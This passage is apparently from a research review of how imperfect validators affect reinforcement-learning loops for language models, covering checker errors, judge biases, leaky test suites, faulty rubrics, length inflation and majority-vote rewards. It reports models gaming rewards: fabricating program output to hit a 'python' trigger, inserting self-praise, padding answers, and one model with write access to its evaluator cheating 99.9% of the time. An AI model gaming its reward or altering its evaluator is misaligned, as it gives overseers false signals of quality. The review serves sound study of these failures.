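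Experiments with random errors broadly agree. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. When they flipped the rewards for half the questions, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

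The formula has limits even here. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4. False accepts also do more harm than false rejects at the same J. In code-generation experiments by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), with J at 0.3, the model's final score was 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 with no errors. Slower learning can also mean a lower final score if the amount of training is fixed.

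The larger problem is that J, like the breakdown point, applies only to what the generator is writing at the time of measurement. In the science loop, J falls from about 0.76 at launch to −0.08 after three rounds. One measurement is enough for random errors, because their rates stay the same as the generator changes. But when an error is exploitable, training itself raises the false-accept rate.

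### What happens when the generator can set off the error

Egashira and colleagues used decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because each question has a known right answer. This let them introduce specific errors into the checker and still measure the true score. They trained two base models by reinforcement learning for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step, and built a different error into the checker for each run. The table gives the percentage of new questions that each model answered correctly in a single attempt.

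| Error built into the checker | Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | OLMo3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No error | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
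| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors delayed learning and lowered accuracy by a few points, or rather more for OLMo3. Rejecting a common format did little lasting harm because the models stopped using it. Systematic false accepts did more harm. When the checker tolerated near misses, it was passing almost every answer by about step 50, so the scores no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones, and accuracy stalled well below its potential.

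Models rewarded for the keyword "Certainly" opened with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic, so they kept what they had learned but stopped improving. Those rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a Python program and then made up its output, since they couldn't run it. Their accuracy fell far below its level before training.

J would have ranked these checkers in the wrong order. The "python" checker rejected no right answers and at first passed very few wrong ones, so its J began near 1. The checker that passed half of all wrong answers at random had a J of 0.5 and did little harm. J could also be misleadingly low. In another run, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which put J close to zero, but Qwen3 switched to Chinese and still learned the arithmetic after a delay. OLMo3 inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector.

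To explain the difference between keywords, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as how much better or worse answers containing the trigger are, on average, than other answers to the same question, as scored by a correct checker. A positive value means the trigger tends to appear in good answers. They then trained OLMo3 about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger, and compared the outcomes with each phrase's conditional advantage and its frequency before training.

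Gupta and Joshi condense the result into a rule, that the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. Both factors do matter, but four of the phrases show that multiplying them gives only a rough guide:

| Conditional advantage | Share of initial answers with the phrase | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
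| +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |

A common phrase that went with bad answers made the model collapse. A rarer one with nearly the same disadvantage did no harm, because training favoured correct answers without it and the phrase died out. Phrases that went with good answers spread even when they were rare, because training already favoured the answers that contained them, and accuracy then stalled. So whether a loop stalls or collapses depends largely on whether the phrase goes with good or bad answers, and a phrase that goes with bad answers has an effect only if it is common enough. Even the rare phrases appeared in at least 5% of the initial answers.

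A trigger can't do damage if the generator never writes it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word "python", and it trained as if the checker were sound. How reliably the checker rewards the trigger also matters. When it rewarded "python" only half the time, the base models didn't exploit it.

Egashira and colleagues also tried a correct checker on some steps. Using it on one step in ten turned most of the plateaus into delays. For "python", that only postponed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took a correct checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning. The faulty checker passed everything they wrote, so they learned only from the correct one.

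The pattern held over three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the errors were invented for an arithmetic checker, and each followed a single clear rule. A real validator may have many overlapping errors.

### How long a loop takes to find a judge's bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, moved the experiment to language-model judges. One judge scored each answer on its merits. A second added half a point when it detected a particular feature, which was either certain words, a fixed layout, a phrase of blessing or the model's praise of its own answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined score in eight runs, one for each feature on each of two task sets, instruction-following tasks and health questions.

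The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Exploitation counted as starting at the step when the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average score and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478. In the other two runs the model never found the bonus, perhaps because the feature was too rare in that kind of text, though it might have found it with longer training.

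When exploitation began depended on how the feature related to real success in the first 60 steps. On the instruction-following tasks, the odds of self-praise appearing in a successful answer were about half those for a failed one, and exploitation began at step 478. It began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers. There were only six runs, but the order matches the arithmetic experiments, where a trigger that accompanied good work spread along with it.

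Once the model found a bonus, it usually exploited that bonus more and more within the next 100 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. When the researchers asked for that layout directly, the model produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The damage also varied by bias. On a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. After training with the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1. With a bonus for either of the other two biases it exploited on health questions, it scored slightly higher than before training. One bias did not take hold until step 478, so a trial of 400 steps would not have revealed it.

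### Leaky tests that did no measurable harm

Programming tests should be a clear example of an exploitable validator. A test suite with gaps passes the same wrong program every time, so the error is as systematic as any that Egashira and colleagues constructed. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a model learns to use such gaps and preregistered the main predictions.

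The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 exercises for 400 steps, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extended tests. Everything else was the same.

The original, leaky tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. When the extra tests were used to score both groups on exercises neither had trained on, the models trained on the leaky tests were only 0.20 points behind. The statistical upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the loss that Zhang had set in advance as meaningful.

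Some of the extra reward was legitimate. Zhang examined all 2,821 accepted programs that had failed the extended tests and could confirm that about 48% were wrong. In many of the other cases, the extended tests were wrong. Still, the loop rewarded more than 1,300 wrong programs without any measurable loss of ability.

The likely explanation is that these errors gave wrong programs no advantage over right ones. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so when both appear among the answers to an exercise, training favours neither. The error then stays in fixed proportion to good work instead of taking over. The exception is an exercise on which every accepted program is wrong, because training can then only push toward wrong code. This happened in about 12% of the groups of answers with at least one accepted program.

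Even so, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow. It also stayed flat for 800 steps in two other model families, although only one of those tests was sensitive enough to rule out modest growth. The models already made the same mistakes before training, and Zhang found no general trick that could spread from one exercise to the next. On the exercise with the most persistent problem, the 55 programs confirmed to be wrong were all different.

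The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the exercises were short. A stronger model might find a trick that these missed. Test suites also become exploitable when the generator can alter them. In an experiment by Wu and Tang (2026) that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model with write access to its evaluator ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems.

### Which way different validators err

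An answer-matching rule compares the generator's final answer with an answer key. It usually errs by rejecting correct answers in an unfamiliar form, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers such rules accepted were right. But on average the rules recognised only 86% to 93% of the correct answers, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. The share of correct answers accepted depends heavily on the checker's settings. In an audit by Xin (2026), four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the key.

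Language-model judges, by contrast, usually accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. On one set of mathematics problems, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a rule passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a language-model judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. J was about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the judge. Researchers have also got some judges to accept answers with no content.

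Test suites pass some wrong programs because they can't try every input. When Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded the tests of HumanEval, another set of programming exercises, 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19–29%. Tests for larger projects have similar gaps. Rajan (2026) sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software, and used an automated attacker to look for known-bad fixes that the tests would accept. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks. A deliberate search for gaps is a harsher test than a model in training that comes across them by chance.

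All of these tendencies have exceptions. One reward model for mathematics passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. When language models wrote replacement tests for the software tasks, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference fix. A rule-based checker can also be too lenient if it checks a substitute for the real requirement. Helff and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles where the task was to state a general rule, but the checker only tested whether the examples got the right labels. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model listed the labels instead of finding the rule.

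A loop can usually learn despite false rejects, though they do some harm. Correcting them raised one model's final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% in a study by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026). Replacing a strict rule with a more flexible judge can do far more harm if the model can exploit the judge's false accepts. Huang and colleagues trained a model with a small fine-tuned judge that had done well on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 iterations, the judge's rewards diverged from those of GPT-4o, which served as an independent check. Accuracy then fell and training collapsed, while training with the rule remained stable.

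### Why better generators need better validators

A validator's error rates also depend on whose work it checks. Rajput and colleagues measured this by having the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, check solutions to grade-school word problems written by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The judge saw the problem and the worked solution but not the answer key, which the researchers used to measure the judge's errors.

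The judge passed 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The rate was similar for the three largest models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, so it seems to level off. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are more convincing. The blind-spot rate measured with one generator may therefore be much higher for a stronger successor.

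A stronger judge passes fewer wrong answers but can also reject correct ones. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini passed 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while two stronger judges passed 5% to 9%. However, one of these, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. Since it passed about one wrong answer in twenty, it must have rejected roughly one correct answer in seven. In a cascade, each false rejection means paying for the expensive model to answer a question the cheaper one had already answered correctly.

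Rajput and colleagues then ran the corrective loop with the 7-billion-parameter model as the student. The judge's estimate of the error in what reached users stayed near 3% throughout, while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. In a comparison run without training, the true error was around 13%, so the judge's estimate was already wrong before the loop increased the error. The estimate stays low almost by construction, because the judge is mostly grading answers it has just accepted.

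None of this harm came from exploitation, since a corrective loop doesn't train on false accepts. More likely, a small model broke down when trained on the hardest questions in another model's style. The experiment still shows that a validator can miss a serious decline.

The evidence comes from a small company, AltSlate Labs, and covers only mathematics. Rajput and colleagues ran the training with a single random seed, so another run could follow a different path. The comparisons of blind-spot rates involved no training, but for some models they use only about 70 wrong answers. The difference between 12% and 55% is well outside the margin of error, but the exact shape of the rise is less certain.

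### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

The failures so far have mostly been errors in checking, but a loop can also reward bad work because its operators asked for the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems. In the paper's loops, each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and a judge decided which criteria the answer met.

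The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (the open model GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies formed a reference panel, which applied the same rubrics but played no part in training. Every 25 iterations, the researchers identified the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and counted how many of these credits all three panel models rejected.

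Under the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. Larger models trained with the weak judge on the medical questions exploited it just as much.

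The judges made ordinary mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, read in claims that the answer never made, or accepted something on the same general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types hardly differed between the judges and barely changed during training. The loop produced more of the errors that the judge was already inclined to miss, as we would expect from repeated selection.

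The strong judge nearly eliminated false credits, but they were not the only problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed judges the answers without the rubric and asked which were better overall, the judges preferred those of the original, untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were less accurate, less relevant and less concise.

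The same thing could happen in the science loop. Suppose its rubric gives one point for mentioning air pressure and another for saying that the wing pushes air downward. An answer that makes both points and adds the false story about the two streams of air gets full marks. The judge has applied the rubric correctly, but this is still a false accept when measured against the target. Better reading by the judge wouldn't prevent it, so the operators would have to add a criterion about false statements.

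The evidence for a faulty rubric is weaker than the evidence for a faulty judge. The rubric-free judges are language models with their own biases, and the panel agreed with human graders only about as well as human graders agree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation also rests on correlations. They found that most of the rubrics' criteria reward an answer for including something. Answers that meet more of these criteria tend to be longer and make more claims, and criteria of this kind don't penalize false claims.

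## Length inflation

Validators other than rubrics also favour longer answers. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, models exploit writing style most often, particularly length. Length is easy to exploit because every answer has one, so the generator doesn't need to discover the feature, and because adding words takes no skill. Among ordinary answers, longer ones are also often better, because a writer who knows more has more to say.

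Length inflation is added length that raises the proxy score without serving the target. Typical signs are repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. But some added length is useful, so a rising word count alone doesn't show inflation.

### From a slight preference to a longer model

The process usually starts with human comparisons. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) measured the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in two public datasets. The preferred answers were about 5% longer in conversations with an assistant and about 8% longer in summaries of Reddit posts. Some of this preference is probably sound, since a longer answer can contain more information.

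The validator then learns the preference for longer answers or already has it. A reward model learns it because length helps predict which answer people chose. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises work in which GPT-4 showed a similar preference as a judge.

When the loop compares answers of equal quality, longer ones win slightly more often. Training on the winners makes the generator's typical answer a little longer, so the next round's candidates all start from that new length. The validator compares them only with one another, so it again favours the longer ones, and nothing brings the length back down.

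A preference for longer answers can account for much of a model's apparent progress. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2024) in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the measured improvement from reinforcement learning with human feedback.

### A worked example

Suppose the judge in the science loop scores each answer as follows:

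score = quality + 0.3 × length.

Quality and length are independent and normally distributed, and both are standardised so that one unit is one standard deviation among the generator's initial answers. For each question, the loop generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The highest of four random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the score is √(1 + 0.3²), or 1.044. Each component gains 1.03 times its covariance with the score, divided by 1.044:

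quality gain = 1.03 × 1 / 1.044 ≈ 0.99

length gain = 1.03 × 0.3 / 1.044 ≈ 0.30.

If the next model's answers match the winners on average and vary as much as before, selecting among them produces the same gains again. A judge with no length bias would have raised quality by 1.03, so the bias removes only 4% of the possible improvement.

As the answers become more alike in quality, the quality gain shrinks and the length gain grows. If s is the standard deviation of quality in the current round, the quality gain is 1.03 × s²/√(s² + 0.09) and the length gain is 1.03 × 0.3/√(s² + 0.09).

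| Spread of quality (s) | Quality gain per round | Length gain per round | Share of score variance due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.03 | 100% |

The judge gives length the same weight in every row. If the answers start at 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, each round adds about 18 words at first and about 62 once quality no longer varies. The average score then still rises by 0.31 a round, though the answers have stopped improving.

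Quality is likely to stop varying before length does. Once an explanation of lift is correct and clear, it can't get much better, but it can always get longer. The answers may also become hard to tell apart. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *AIPO* that preferred and rejected answers were much more alike when one model had written both than when they came from an existing dataset. They argue that this makes it difficult for a reward model to rank the answers accurately. The loop can't select for differences in quality that its judge can't detect.

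### How a small bias in the data doubled the length

Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on each of their two datasets. Although the preferred answers in the data were only 5% to 8% longer, the trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range in the data. The answers became longer as the pull toward the starting model became weaker.

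A model trained with DPO also implies a reward model. An answer's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. On answers from the original data, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On the trained model's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of its variation. The bias became strong only in answers unlike those in the original data, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, so a check on that data would have missed it.

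In the conversation experiment, the answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. With further training, only the length and the KL divergence kept rising.

Park and colleagues then subtracted a penalty of α times the answer's length from the reward, which gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won and less to the others. With the penalty, the win rate improved steadily over two passes through the data. The final model beat the unpenalised one, though its answers were almost half as long and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. Across all their settings, the penalty had no significant effect on win rates at a given β, raising them slightly on conversations and lowering them slightly on summaries. Since GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, shorter answers that win just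 as often are probably better.

### Three iterations of a model that grades itself

Park and colleagues trained on fixed data, whereas Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran a loop in which the same model was both generator and validator. They began with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new instruction and scored each out of 5, with credit for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for DPO training, and the resulting model wrote and graded the answers in the next iteration.

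The researchers measured progress with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1, before training on its own grades | 1,092 | 9.94% |
| Iteration 2 | 1,552 | 15.38% |
| Iteration 3 | 2,552 | 20.44% |

Length grew by 42% in the second iteration and 64% in the third, while the gain in win rate fell from 5.4 to 5.1 points. A fourth iteration raised the win rate by only 2.5 points. The worked example predicts this pattern as answers become more alike in quality, but there are too few iterations to rule out other explanations.

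Some of the gains were real. When the researchers compared answers to 50 instructions blind, they also found that later models beat the baseline by a wider margin. The model's grading also improved, as its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third iterations. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rates, but the raw figures don't show how much.

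### What a length-controlled win rate measures

Dubois and colleagues (2024) developed a correction for this problem. They fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how difficult the instruction is, and how much the two answers differ in length. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

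Controlling for length seems to bring AlpacaEval closer to human judgement. On the LMSYS Arena, people vote between answers from two unnamed models. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the correction raised AlpacaEval's agreement with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

Shen and colleagues show how much correcting for length can change a result. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preference pairs, first using answers from an existing dataset and then using answers the model had written itself. The same reward model ranked both sets. The model's raw win rate was 8.8 points higher with its own answers, but its length-controlled win rate was only 2.9 points higher. Its answers had grown from 1,623 to 2,198 characters.

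A length-controlled win rate is still an estimate from an automatic judge. It can discount useful detail along with padding, and it doesn't correct the judge's other biases. The estimate is also less reliable for a model whose answers are almost never as short as the baseline's.

### What length penalties achieved over several rounds

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three iterations of DPO. A separate reward model chose the better answer in each pair. In one version, they penalised length from the second iteration on.

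*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, a method that uses the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model as the validator. Park and colleagues had found that this reward is biased toward length. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a training pair. Without a length penalty, the winning answer in the first round was on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing one.

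DICE chooses the penalty by searching for the value that makes winners and losers about equally long on average, rather than by trial training runs. The table shows AlpacaEval results from both studies, with DICE applied for one round to a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
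| Iterative DPO, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| DICE, no penalty | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| DICE, calculated penalty | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| DICE, double that penalty | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |

For iterative DPO, the length penalty lowered the raw win rate but raised the length-controlled one. The penalised model's answers were almost exactly as long as the baseline's, so its two win rates were nearly equal.

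The starting model for DICE had a raw win rate of 10.7% and a length-controlled rate of 12.7%. Training without a length penalty raised the raw rate by 4.7 points but the length-controlled rate by only 0.6, so nearly all of the apparent gain depended on length. The calculated penalty improved both measures. Doubling it made the answers so short that the model won less often than before training.

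A penalty that makes winners and losers equally long also assumes that good answers should be no longer than bad ones. That assumption was reasonable for these general instructions, but it would be a poor one for questions that need long answers.

The iterative DPO study may show another drawback. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 73.7% after the first iteration to 65.8% after the third, with most of the drop in the second. The cause is unclear because the second iteration was both the first to use a penalty and the first to train the model on its own answers, and Liu and colleagues report no mathematics result for the unpenalised version.

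In reinforcement learning, a model can exploit a simple length penalty. If the penalty is subtracted from the original reward, the model can raise its total reward just by writing less, whether or not the answer is any good. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that every penalty strength it tested led to rapid shortening and worse task performance. It got better results by multiplying the original reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. With this method, a wrong answer with a reward of zero gains nothing from being short.

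Even this method can mislead training when answers are close in quality, because a small adjustment for length can move an answer's reward across its group's average. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied the multiplied reward to stored groups of answers. With finely graded rewards, the length term reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of answers, compared with 0.3% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail.

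Weng and colleagues therefore compare quality first, then give a bonus only to above-average answers that are shorter than the other good ones. On two models, this cut length by about 32% compared with training on quality alone and kept 98% to 102% of the improvement in benchmark scores. Two other methods, including Li and colleagues' method, kept 68% to 76% of the improvement at similar lengths. Weng and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, and another language model judged two of the three benchmarks.

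### When longer answers are better

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the extra length can be useful. Li and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with versions that limited response length. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, a limit of about 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments) cut the average response from 5,788 tokens to 1,438, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.2% to 86.5%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the same limit cut the average from 12,885 tokens to 3,419, but accuracy fell from 41.0% to 32.5%.

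Most of the extra length on MATH500 was therefore unnecessary, while some, but not all, of the extra length on AIME was useful. Li and colleagues' own method, which adjusts to the typical length for each problem, reduced the average length on AIME to 8,760 tokens and raised accuracy to 44.0%.

The training formula can also make answers longer, even with a perfect validator. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, generates several answers to a question and calculates an advantage for each. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then divides each answer's effect on the model by the answer's length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 for a 100-token answer but only 0.001 for a 1,000-token answer.

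Because GRPO divides by answer length, it discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones, and wrong answers can grow longer over time. Among correct answers, it favours short ones. A 2025 correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. If length grows mainly in wrong answers, the formula is a likely cause. If it grows in answers that the validator wrongly accepts, the validator is the more likely cause.

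Operators can separate inflation from useful length by comparing the quality of answers of the same length. Suppose the science loop's answers grow from 150 words in the first round to 300 in the sixth. The operators could ask the models from both rounds for explanations of about 150 words, then test students who have each read one model's explanations. If students still learn more from the later model's explanations, that model has improved in some way other than length.

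If the later model is better only at 300 words, the extra material needs its own test. The operators could give some students the full explanation and others a version without the additions. If both groups learn equally well, the additions are inflation. The judge can't replace the students because its preference for length is what is being tested.

Park and colleagues made a simpler comparison between models whose answers had the same average length. Some reached that length through a length penalty, and others through a stronger constraint to stay close to the starting model. GPT-4 preferred the models trained with the length penalty, whose win rates were close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries. The extra training had therefore added something besides length, at least in GPT-4's judgement.

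A search for repeated text takes less work but misses padding that makes the same point again in different words. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model on mathematics by rewarding format and length, without an answer key. To check for padding, the paper measured the longest repeated passage in each response. Repetition fell within 15 training steps and stayed low, and the model became better at mathematics.

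A loop can also drift toward answers that are too short. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), a model that handles text and images learned to write shorter and shorter answers while its accuracy reward improved. Some of the answers were correct but incomplete, so the researchers added a penalty for answers that were too short.

### A run that filled the token limit

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately let a model exploit surface features. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy score weighted citations at 1.0, legal jargon at 0.7 and length at 0.3, and ignored whether the answer was correct. They instructed the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" and limited each response to 256 tokens.

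The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 over the second half. In that half, the proxy score averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03. The true reward gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

The average true reward understates the damage from training. Before training, the model answered 50% of the test questions correctly and 40% wrongly, for an average of only 0.10. After training, it answered 7.2% correctly and gave no usable answer to 89%, so the average was again close to zero.

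Length changed more than the other features, although it had the smallest weight, probably because the model could easily add words to any response, while citations and jargon were rare at the start. But on Sahoo and Shenk's scale, the extra words added roughly 0.4 points, so most of the 1.02 came from citations and jargon.

The answers may be missing because the model filled the 256-token limit and was cut off before the final line. The proxy kept rewarding extra length up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows. Alternatively, the model may have learned to avoid answering. Sahoo and Shenk note that a test with a higher limit could distinguish these explanations, but they have not run it. The evidence comes from a single training run.

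### Whether a length penalty moves the drift elsewhere

A judge that scores long answers higher may also score answers higher for headings, bullet points or a confident tone. If a penalty removes the reward for length, the loop could drift toward one of these instead.

If formatting also has a weight of 0.3 in the worked example and is independent of length and quality, it increases by 0.28 standard deviations per round while quality still varies fully. A penalty that exactly cancels the preference for length raises this only slightly, to 0.30. Once quality stops varying, formatting increases by 0.73 per round without the penalty and 1.03 with it, which is about 40% faster. If longer answers also tend to have more formatting, the penalty would hold back some of the increase in both.

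There is little direct evidence on whether models trained with a length penalty exploit other features instead. Park and colleagues warn that their penalty may not prevent this. At the same average length, their penalised models had moved further from the starting model than unpenalised ones and won more often. The extra movement could have been towards better content or towards some other style that GPT-4 rates highly, and win rates can't distinguish between the two.

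Length and formatting often appear together. In an example from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model ranked a long answer with detailed, step-by-step explanations above a short, correct one, even though the long answer only looked careful and didn't follow the required format. The paper suggests that such mistakes become more likely when the reward model chooses from more candidates, because more elaborate answers are then available.

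Some researchers try to correct both biases at once. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model whose scores depend less on length than those of comparable models. The model was also 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points more accurate on difficult comparisons designed with surface features that misrepresent quality. These results show that the validator improved on a fixed test, but they don't show what a generator would learn from it over many rounds.

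Other kinds of drift can remain after length is controlled. When Weng and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, on quality alone, its score on difficult conversations, as judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 28.3 to 60.2, but its score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 53.0 to 40.1. With their length control, responses were about a third shorter, but the IFBench score was still 39.0.

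## Loops that reward agreement or confidence

Some loops reward a model for giving the same answer each time it is asked a question, or for assigning high probability to what it writes. These loops need no answer key, reward model or judge, so their operators can train on any list of questions. They depend on the model's consistent or confident answers being right more often than its other answers. That is usually true before training, but training on the reward can make it false.

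### Majority voting on one problem

Suppose a loop trains on the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?" There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. A common mistake is to forget the overlap and answer 53.

The generator writes eight solutions to a question. A short program extracts the final answers and finds 47 three times, 53 twice, and 41, 46 and 48 once each. The most common answer, 47, becomes the label. Each solution ending in 47 gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning then updates the generator using these rewards. When the question comes up again, the most common answer among the updated generator's solutions becomes the new label.

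Here the vote is right. A weaker model's eight solutions might look like this:

| Final answer | Solutions | Reward from the vote | Reward from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 47 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 33, 41, 46, 48, 60 | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

The label is now wrong, but five of the eight rewards are still correct. Wrong answers tend to scatter, so most of them miss the wrong label as well and rightly earn nothing. Whenever the label is wrong, the share of correct rewards is

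1 − (share of samples with the majority answer) − (share with the correct answer).

When the label is right, all the rewards are correct.

Zuo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in test-time reinforcement learning, their version of this method. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority labels in that study were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. If both figures are right, about 87% of the rewards on questions with a wrong label must have been correct.

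The 92% overstates how good the signal is. In the table, the reward of 0 is correct for 41 and incorrect for 47, but both answers lose probability to 53. When a question's label is wrong, the vote rejects every correct answer, so the signal factor J can't be positive. J is then minus the share of wrong answers that match the label, so J is −0.29 in the table. When the label is right, J is 1.

When wrong answers are scattered, training therefore pushes strongly in the right direction on some questions and weakly in the wrong direction on others. The push in the wrong direction grows as the wrong answers converge. If six of the eight solutions said 53 and only one gave the correct answer, 47, J would be −0.86 and only one reward in eight would be correct.

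### Why one answer to every question earns full marks

The vote compares a model's answers only with one another. A model that solves every problem earns the maximum average reward of 1, and so does a model that answers "1" to every problem. A model whose samples match the majority 60% of the time earns 0.6. It can raise that score by getting better at mathematics or by giving the same answer more often, whatever the problem.

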